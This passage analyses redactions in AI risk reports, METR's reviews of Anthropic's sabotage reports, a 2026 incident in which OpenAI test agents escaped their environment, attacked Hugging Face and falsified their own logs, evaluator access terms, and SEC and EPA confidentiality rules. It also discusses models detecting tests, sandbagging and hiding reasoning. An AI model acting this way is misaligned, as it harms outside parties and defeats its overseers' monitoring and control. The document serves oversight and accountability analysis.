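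The argument could still be right. If rivals would copy the methods, publishing them would speed up the whole industry, and nobody could reverse it. But it only justifies keeping the details from people who could use them to build faster models or who might pass them on. It gives little reason to withhold them from a regulator with good security, or to withhold a general description, such as whether the speedup comes mostly from writing code or from choosing better experiments.

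McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, which is close to the test Anthropic's policy uses for a significant redaction. But that test applies only to Anthropic's risk reports, so an outside evaluator's report can lose just as much text without triggering any requirement under the policy.

### Publishing the finding without the recipe

Developers can often publish informative findings safely by withholding the details that produced them. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, takes this approach. It is meant to help developers report such tests clearly enough for outsiders to judge how rigorous they were. Another proposal would have developers report results before and after they add safeguards.

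Such reporting could help readers judge a result like the one on the invented page about a biological test, where novices completed 40% of the planning tasks with the model and 25% without it. If a developer publishes only the two percentages, readers know the result but can't tell how much to believe it.

Suppose each group had 20 novices, and each novice attempted one task. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 15 percentage points would then run from about −14 to +44, so the test couldn't show whether the model helped. With 400 novices in each group, the interval would run from about 9 to 21, and the model almost certainly helped. The number of participants is useless to a terrorist and nearly useless to a competitor, but readers can't interpret the result without it. The same is true of how much training the novices had, how long they worked, who graded them and whether the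 model might have seen the tasks before. Keeping the prompts confidential doesn't justify omitting these details.

Now suppose that the 40% came from a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, and that novices using the public version completed 27% of the tasks. Each figure answers a different question:

| | Tasks completed | Gain over no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 25% | – |
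| Public version, with safeguards | 27% | 2 points |
| Same model, without safeguards | 40% | 15 points |

The public version gives very little help, as long as nobody gets around the safeguards. The last row shows how much help a thief could get from a copy of the weights, and so how much depends on the developer's security. Publishing only the 27% figure makes the model look harmless, and publishing only the 40% figure makes the product look more dangerous than it is. Reporting both shows how much the safeguards reduce the help users get, without revealing how the safeguards work.

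Disclosing the 40% would probably add little to the risk of theft. A developer might object that thieves could learn from it that the weights are worth stealing, but developers already reveal this when they announce stronger protections for a model. In its February report, for example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as having high levels of biological and chemical knowledge and listed it among the models under its enhanced protections. A determined thief would learn little more from a percentage, but a reader who wants to know whether the protections are adequate would learn a lot.

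Figures like these would also make the verdicts in risk reports easier to check. The February report rated the risk of helping people with limited resources to make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new types as low but with substantial uncertainty. These phrases express doubt honestly, but two readers could accept both and still differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of the danger. Readers lose little when a prompt or scoring method is redacted, as long as the public text includes the supporting numbers. If those are missing too, readers have only a verbal rating, even when there is a good reason for each redaction.

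## Reports from people who saw the withheld material

Someone who reads only the public version of a risk report can't tell whether the missing passages would change their mind. A few outsiders have read both versions and published their opinions of the cuts. Most of these opinions come from METR, which first reviewed a pilot report on sabotage risk that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own does something that contributes to a later catastrophe.

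### METR's four questions

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft of its pilot sabotage risk report, the planned redactions and the replacement text. It asked METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answers the four questions about redactions that Anthropic's policy has since adopted for mandatory reviews. These cover the redactions' scope, their justification, the balance between the company's interests and transparency, and whether any redaction matters to METR's disagreements with the report.

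METR found that Anthropic had removed relatively little. The cuts covered technical details of how the company filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which only someone with both the full and redacted versions can do. A similar statement about the February 2026 risk report would have shown whether that report's missing section number was a mistake.

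Anthropic said it made the cuts either to prevent misuse or to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything removed fell under one of these reasons. It thought publishing any of the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done harm, and concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance".

Two of the redacted items were nevertheless material. METR needed to know that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was similar enough to Opus 4 for the same report to cover both. The evidence was an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both, but recommended summarising them. The final public version says that Anthropic shared this evidence with METR.

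A redaction can be justified and still remove something that readers need. In this case METR's assurance partly makes up for the missing information, but METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates it received, so readers who rely on its assurance are also relying on Anthropic for those estimates.

### The checklist answers

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. These included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose in tests, and that training had not penalised it for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

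METR published the list of assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers, or even whether Anthropic had confirmed each assumption. A rival would probably learn little from most of the yeses. A no would reveal more, and if Anthropic published only the yeses, readers could infer the noes. Withholding every answer prevents this, but it also conceals much information that probably isn't sensitive. METR doesn't criticise the decision, and the explanations that came with the answers may have been more sensitive than the answers.

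In one of its answers, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This is probably the best evidence in the review for giving outsiders confidential access, because the public never saw the document containing the original answer, and Anthropic only investigated it because METR asked.

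METR also tried to check the answers with employees. Anthropic let it interview staff who had not seen the company's responses, and put out an open call for volunteers. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview could easily miss a problem, but the method is good because an employee who hasn't seen the official answer can't simply repeat it.

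A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, and it made no changes. However, the published version followed a long exchange that the public did not see. An earlier version listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in the meantime.

### Redacted evidence or a weak argument

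The report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same four questions to them.

Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions "intellectual property protection". METR thought one of these four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside. So one of the five redactions was a little too broad, and two of the labels were slightly inaccurate. METR reported that the redacted text did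 not greatly influence its conclusions.

METR had much bigger complaints about the argument. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model could recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. It also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to support such a limit. In Anthropic's final count, none of them believed that the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered differently, including two who said it was already possible. Four of the five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

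The same survey was the main evidence in the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found more problems with it:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, every one of them would have picked it.
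- The title and introduction told employees that the survey would help to rule a danger level in or out, and one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- The fifth employee whom Anthropic followed up with never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because of its own tests and because, since the model's release, nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field of research.

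METR read all five redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report and still found the argument weak, so redaction was not the main reason it was unconvincing. Restoring redacted text does not fix a badly designed survey. The risk report's section on automated research had no redactions for METR to judge.

But information that Anthropic neither published nor redacted did affect METR's assessment. METR noted that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Anthropic privately showed METR some of this, along with examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered it meaningful additional evidence that the risk was low. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop at least two objections and soften another.

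Some of the private answers were less flattering. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, so the model was probably worse at sabotage than the published score suggested. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but made it slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed errors. Anthropic also said that an automated check for harmful incentives had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks, though a basic human review found those tasks no more worrying than the rest.

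Anthropic left out evidence that would have helped its case, although in the theory of disclosure a company that stays silent is usually hiding bad news. Anthropic may have thought the information was sensitive, or that writing it up properly was too much work. METR did not review whether these omissions were appropriate in either case. Readers who count a report's redactions, or even judge each one carefully, therefore learn little about how much of the relevant evidence the report contains.

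Confidential review improved what the public could read. After METR commented on the 11 February draft, Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR still recommends reading its review of the earlier draft, because that review shows what Anthropic had written before an outsider pointed out the problems.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

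In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR published another with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had invited both groups to investigate. The comparison below draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

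| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | From before the attack to the days after it | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July on |
| Subject | The whole incident, OpenAI's response and its planned changes | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Evidence shown | Mostly text, with a timeline and an invented example of an agent's message | Messages, up to 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, and others in paraphrase |
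| Notable findings | OpenAI didn't know about the breach for about a week | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |

The two reports overlap too little for either to confirm much of the other. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation, so their report can't confirm what OpenAI wrote about its monitoring failures. METR and Redwood also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published. Where the two reports do overlap, they aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation.

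OpenAI's report included some embarrassing facts. According to Forlini, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and found out three days later that its own agents were responsible. It also admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and their real messages, some of which its staff had already shown at a security conference. Confidentiality is hard to defend as a reason for withholding messages that a conference audience has seen, although OpenAI may simply have wanted a shorter report. The outside researchers' agreed questions included what prompts and instructions the agents had received.

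### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in this sample, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen more simply, by whether the agent had used the main message board where the agents were communicating without permission. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

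With the better data, the researchers corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' joint project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. A report written after the first two days would have contained mistakes like this, and readers could not have found them.

Even the larger set was incomplete. METR and Redwood took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they had only a little over 90% of that activity because most transcripts were missing a small part. They also found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts, because agents had experimented with tampering with their own logs. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the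 researchers saw no evidence to the contrary. The known gaps seem to come mostly from technical resets and the agents themselves, so they aren't good evidence that OpenAI was hiding something.

The investigators couldn't run the internal model that had led the attack, so they couldn't test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI said that it had restricted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either, which would mean the restriction didn't single out outsiders.

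The researchers also had far too much text to read. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free use of its models for the analysis, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the output of these analysis agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". OpenAI controlled both the researchers' access to the raw transcripts and the time they had to study them, and access is much less useful without that time.

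### What a redaction statement covers

The outside report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. Some of the cuts are visible, including certain quantities and part of one agent's name. OpenAI also limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property, although the private version had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased others in curly brackets.

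Intellectual property concerns don't easily explain a fixed limit on the number of excerpts. OpenAI should remove any excerpt that reveals a trade secret, even if it is the only one, and a 31st excerpt that reveals no secret should be as harmless as the first. The best argument for the limit is that rivals might learn something from a large sample of a model's reasoning that no single excerpt would reveal, for instance by training their own models on the sample. That's plausible for thousands of excerpts, but less so for a hundred.

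The opening statement covers less than it may seem to. In its earlier report on four AI companies, METR wrote that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not flagged these removals in its summary statement or elsewhere. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. So a statement that flags no problems means that METR considers its conclusions sound and adequately explained, not that readers have seen all the evidence.

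In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, the researchers admitted that they had worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their substantive claims.

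The admission makes those claims more believable, because people trying to mislead readers would probably have left it out. But it is also a reason to discount the tone. Describing the exercise as an "excellent precedent" might be gentler than the evidence warrants, though the count of 700 attacking agents is unlikely to be.

Critics said the report wasn't independent because the team was too small, the questions too narrow and OpenAI's powers too great. They argued that a company that can cut the text and decide whom to invite next time doesn't need to censor much. In OpenAI's defence, it had no obligation to invite anyone, it supplied more data when the researchers asked, and it let them publish a detailed and unflattering account of its agents.

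The critics' strongest objection is to the investigation's scope. The researchers could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training. They also could not investigate the attacks that OpenAI's agents were still making on its infrastructure after 13 July. Such limits keep information from the public at least as effectively as redactions, but nobody has to justify them passage by passage. METR and Redwood did at least tell readers what was out of scope.

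### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal material, should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to two people familiar with the talks, the companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October.

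The companies feared that evaluators' staff might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such risks justify secure computers, supervised access and strict rules on changing jobs, but they don't explain why a developer should approve an evaluator's conclusions.

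Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

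Anthropic requires its approval for newcomers' reports because an inexperienced evaluator may well misunderstand something. That isn't really a confidentiality claim, and the company could correct a misunderstanding by commenting on a draft or publishing a reply. Requiring approval also lets it stop an accurate report.

The wording of a contract can have the same effect. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The clause is normal, but how much it restricts depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything the evaluator learns on the premises, the evaluator would need the company's consent to publish any findings.

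In a September open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the letter also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture's AI business Faculty, doesn't seem to meet that condition, because Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation.

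### The terms since October

Anthropic settled its terms with METR soon after the dispute became public. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

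OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

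| Arrangement | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, early 2026 | Sensitive information, or the whole review by veto | That Anthropic made redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether the cuts mattered to the conclusions, and a description in agreed wording |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Narrowly defined passages, with no veto over findings | Why it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the contents |
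| Apollo at OpenAI, since November 2026 | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

The right to object publicly is an improvement on the earlier terms. If METR can write that it considers a redaction unjustified, an overbroad claim has a downside for the developer even though the text stays secret.

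Apollo has a similar right over what OpenAI employees tell it. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers can then draw their own conclusions from the refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason to attest to anything that is true and reasonably harmless.

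Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR, the only one in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Publication could do the most damage in biology, so Anthropic has good reason to check the text for hazardous details. That justifies removing those details, but the approval requirement covers the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

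OpenAI's agreements attracted more criticism. Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access, and thezvi argued that these terms fell well short. The projects are short, evaluators don't get access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed. Even so, thezvi called the evaluators good choices and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

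Mother Jones was harsher, and objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The objection about interviews is strong, because although protecting a trade secret may require keeping evaluators away from certain documents or making them promise to keep a conversation private, it seldom requires the company to choose which employees they interview.

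### How much weight the reviews can bear

METR judged the marked redactions in the pilot and Opus 4.6 reports and found them mostly reasonable. This is mildly good news about Anthropic, but two reports is a very small sample. If a third of a company's risk reports contained seriously overbroad redactions, two reports picked at random would still both be free of them 4 times in 9. Anthropic also volunteered these two, so they weren't a random sample. A company that redacted more aggressively would have less reason to invite a review, so METR's verdicts provide almost no evidence about developers that haven't asked for one.

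Vetoes would distort the record even if companies used them rarely. If 4 of 20 reviews severely criticised the redactions and companies blocked 2 of those 4, the public would see 2 severe criticisms in 18 reviews, a rate of 11% instead of 20%. There's no sign that a company has blocked a METR review, but the public might not know if one had. In its assessment of four companies, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which, judging by its name, would have let a company withdraw without publicity.

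METR doesn't take payment from developers for these assessments, and it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. So a developer can't threaten its income the way a client can threaten an auditor's. But a developer can stop inviting METR, and METR has written openly that this possibility influences its decisions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

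An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has some reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt, so its finding that redactions are justified is weaker evidence than the same finding from someone with legal powers of access. Readers can take its criticism more or less at face value, because an evaluator that calls a developer's evidence inadequate could lose its access. METR's criticisms of the employee survey are therefore among the most reliable parts of these reviews, and they mostly concern Anthropic's arguments rather than the material it withheld.

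### Employees

Employees can see more than any invited visitor, but they may not be able to tell anyone safely. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Protecting safety secrets did not require a lifelong ban on criticism, and while the ban was secret, outsiders may have mistaken former employees' silence for approval.

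The law now gives employees some protection, mostly when they talk to the authorities. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has shielded people from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. California's SB 53 adds protection for certain safety staff, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee who thinks a redaction is unlawful can therefore show the redacted material to an official, but has much less protection if the redaction is excessive but lawful.

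These laws also weren't written for conversations with outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. All three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi.

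Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared and with whom. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets, but even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious than the rules require if they don't know what they may share. Evaluators then learn less from interviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, it asked whether anyone had made an internal complaint about the report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risk. That answer is reassuring only if employees felt free to complain. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, so that employees could talk to someone who may already have permission to see the material.

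## What happened when other industries marked their own secrets

Outside evaluators have published assessments of only a handful of AI developers' redactions. Companies in other industries have made thousands of confidentiality claims, and regulators have reviewed many of them. In a few cases the rules changed, so researchers could compare what companies withheld before and after.

### Company contracts after 2019

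American public companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online for investors. Rivals can read them too, so the SEC lets companies black out sensitive terms such as prices and quantities. Until 2019, a company was supposed to ask first. It mailed the SEC an unredacted copy with an application justifying each redaction, and if the SEC refused, the company had to refile the contract with the text restored. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), permission lasted only as long as the contract did.

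In April 2019 the SEC stopped requiring companies to ask permission before redacting information in these filings. A company now marks each redaction with brackets and states on the first page that the missing information is "not material", meaning unimportant to investors. At first, publishing the information also had to be likely to cause competitive harm. In November 2020, after the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* decision, the SEC replaced this with a looser requirement that the company treat the information as private. Redactions made under the new system do not expire. SEC staff can still demand the full text and the reasons for redacting it, but they check only a selection of filings.

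This is fairly close to the American AI laws, under which a developer redacts first and explains briefly. The main difference is that SEC staff have a standing right to see what was redacted.

When it adopted the rule, the SEC predicted that companies would rarely redact anything its staff would have refused. It pointed to its record over the previous five fiscal years, when it received about 6,500 applications, granted about 95% of them and formally denied one. But nearly 12% of the applications had asked for more than the staff would accept. Companies had to narrow about 11% before the SEC granted them, and they withdrew almost 1% because the staff thought investors would probably care about the information.

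That record also can't show what companies do when they don't have to apply. One law firm told the SEC that legal fees for seven applications it had worked on ranged from about $35,000 to over $200,000. A company that pays this much, and knows that an official will read the application, has good reason to leave out its weakest claims. The high approval rate may have resulted from the review that the SEC was about to give up.

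In *Silent Treatment*, Wilhelm and Byrne estimated how many redacted exhibits companies filed each year by searching for the phrases companies use to announce a redaction.

| Year | Redacted exhibits | Per 100 contract exhibits filed | Per 100 public companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2012–2018 | 2,635 | 11 | 32 |
| 2019 | 2,704 | 14 | 36 |
| 2020 | 3,944 | 18 | 53 |
| 2021 | 4,968 | 19 | 62 |
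| 2022 | 4,247 | 19 | 48 |

The 2022 figure is 61% above the earlier average, even though most companies had to file fewer contracts by then. Most of the increase in the rate per contract came before the SEC loosened the legal test, so the end of prior approval seems to have mattered more than the change in the test.

Some of the rise may have innocent explanations. Small companies that couldn't afford an application could now redact terms that had always qualified. Public companies had also grown larger on average, and larger companies probably sign more sensitive contracts. The rule changed for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. Companies had also changed their wording, so the searches for the later years had to use additional phrases, which could have affected the count. Wilhelm and Byrne, corporate lawyers who broadly welcome the change, still think that many companies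 are "testing the limits".

If companies in 2022 had overreached at the old rate of nearly 12%, about 500 of that year's redacted exhibits would have had overly broad redactions. This is a rough estimate because one application could cover several exhibits. The true number could be higher if the prospect of review had been deterring companies from overreaching, or lower if most of the new redactions were easy to make and harmless.

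### Whether the redactions mattered to investors

Under the SEC's original test, companies could withhold information only if it would help a competitor and wouldn't interest an investor. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, call these two conditions inherently contradictory. They couldn't read the hidden text, so they looked for its effects in the stock market.

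SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023) summarises research on filings with material contracts from January 2007 to April 2019. Over the 253 trading days after each filing, share prices took longer to reflect information about companies that had redacted their contracts than about companies that had not. Purchases and sales by insiders, such as executives trading their own company's shares, both rose significantly just after the company filed a redacted contract, as one would expect if insiders knew something valuable that other investors couldn't read.

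After the 2019 change, companies redacted 23% more often. (Wilhelm and Byrne's larger figure compares a single later year with a seven-year average, so the two needn't agree.) The rise in insider trading after redacted filings also became larger. The delay in share prices did not increase, which gives some support to the SEC's view that the change would do little harm. Companies with high profits and heavy research spending, which have the most to protect, were the most likely to start redacting.

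*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su, describes another study of redaction. To estimate what managers privately knew, they took the level of short selling (betting that a share price will fall) and removed the part that other factors could explain. The remainder predicted poor returns and later corrections to overstated accounts, so it seems to track bad news that the public hasn't heard.

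Companies with more of this hidden bad news applied for more redactions in the following quarter. The link was stronger where managers faced less risk of lawsuits, held more shares or options, or had fewer large institutions watching them. What happened afterwards also depended on the circumstances:

- When the bad-news measure was high, companies that made more applications went on to do worse, both in their accounts and in the stock market.
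- When it was low, companies that made more applications went on to do better, which suggests that they were protecting something valuable.

Economic models of silence predict this mixture, in which companies redact both real secrets and bad news. It happened even when companies still had to ask permission to redact. SEC staff could check a redaction against the rules, but they couldn't easily know which prices or quantities would later disappoint investors.

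Saavedra (2019) found that even when the SEC required prior approval, companies often withheld potentially material terms of their loan agreements without it. Redactions were more common when the lender was earning unusually high profits from the loan, and borrowers with redacted agreements were more likely to return to the same lead lender. So the secrecy may have benefited the lender at least as much as the company that filed the document. When an AI developer cites a contract with a partner as its reason for withholding information, it is similarly unclear whose interest the secrecy serves.

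Outsiders can't count how often the SEC now objects. According to Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2023), the SEC doesn't publish the staff's comments on redacted exhibits, or the companies' replies, although it does publish its correspondence about other parts of a filing. Wilhelm and Byrne knew of no serious penalty for an improper redaction. A company deciding how much to black out therefore has no public record of anyone getting into trouble for going too far. (AI developers may soon make these decisions about their own contracts. Anthropic has filed a prospectus, and a listed company can use the SEC's rule for its agreements with chip or cloud suppliers.)

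### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency information about their products and lets them claim parts of it as confidential. For the law's first forty years, companies mostly didn't have to justify a claim unless the agency challenged it.

In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential, according to EPA officials. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. This suggests that some companies hadn't expected to defend their claims. It doesn't mean that nearly all claims were bad, because officials presumably challenged the ones that looked weakest.

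Congress rewrote the law in 2016. For most kinds of information the new rules work like this:

1. The company must justify the claim when it makes it.
2. The EPA must review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of other claims that aren't exempt. It has 90 days for each.
3. If the agency refuses a claim, it must give written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal court.
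4. An approved claim expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again.

The law exempts some categories from routine justification and review, including production processes and sales information. It also keeps a 1976 rule that health and safety studies of marketed chemicals get no confidentiality protection, except for parts that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. Companies and the agency argued for years about whether a chemical's name counted as part of the study, which matters because a study of an unnamed chemical is of little use to people who want to know what they have been exposed to.

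The 2016 law also gave more people access to confidential information. State governments can obtain it, and so can doctors, nurses and emergency workers who need it to treat somebody, usually after signing an agreement. Before the law, a claim meant to keep information from competitors could also prevent a state's own environmental officials from seeing it.

Unlike the SEC, the EPA publishes running totals of its decisions. The earliest row below comes from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics*, and the latest from the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. The rows between come from older copies of that EPA page.

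| Decisions up to | All claims approved | All claims refused | Some approved, some refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 523 | 5 | – |
| January 2021 | 882 (56%) | 602 (38%) | 97 (6%) |
| October 2024 | 6,333 (62%) | 2,846 (28%) | 1,050 (10%) |
| April 2025 | 6,483 (61%) | 3,042 (28%) | 1,168 (11%) |

By April 2025 the agency had refused at least part of the company's claim in 39% of the cases it decided. Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. If withdrawals count as failures, about 42% of claims failed at least partly on review.

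A refusal doesn't always mean that the information was harmless to publish. A company can lose a real secret by sending in a poor justification or none at all, and the totals don't separate those refusals from the rest. The cases the agency decided weren't a random sample either. Even so, 39% is far above the 12% or so of applications that the SEC made companies narrow or withdraw. Different standards at the two agencies could explain the gap, but so could the cost of making a claim, since a chemical company could tick a box while a listed company had to pay a lawyer to argue each redaction.

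By June 2019 the EPA had refused only five cases and approved more than 500, which might have suggested that companies claimed confidentiality very carefully. Over roughly the next year and a half it refused 597 and approved 359. The agency may have started with easy cases, or become stricter. In the six months after it published its October 2024 totals, it decided 464 more cases and approved only 150 of them in full, although corrections to older figures could account for some of the change in the totals.

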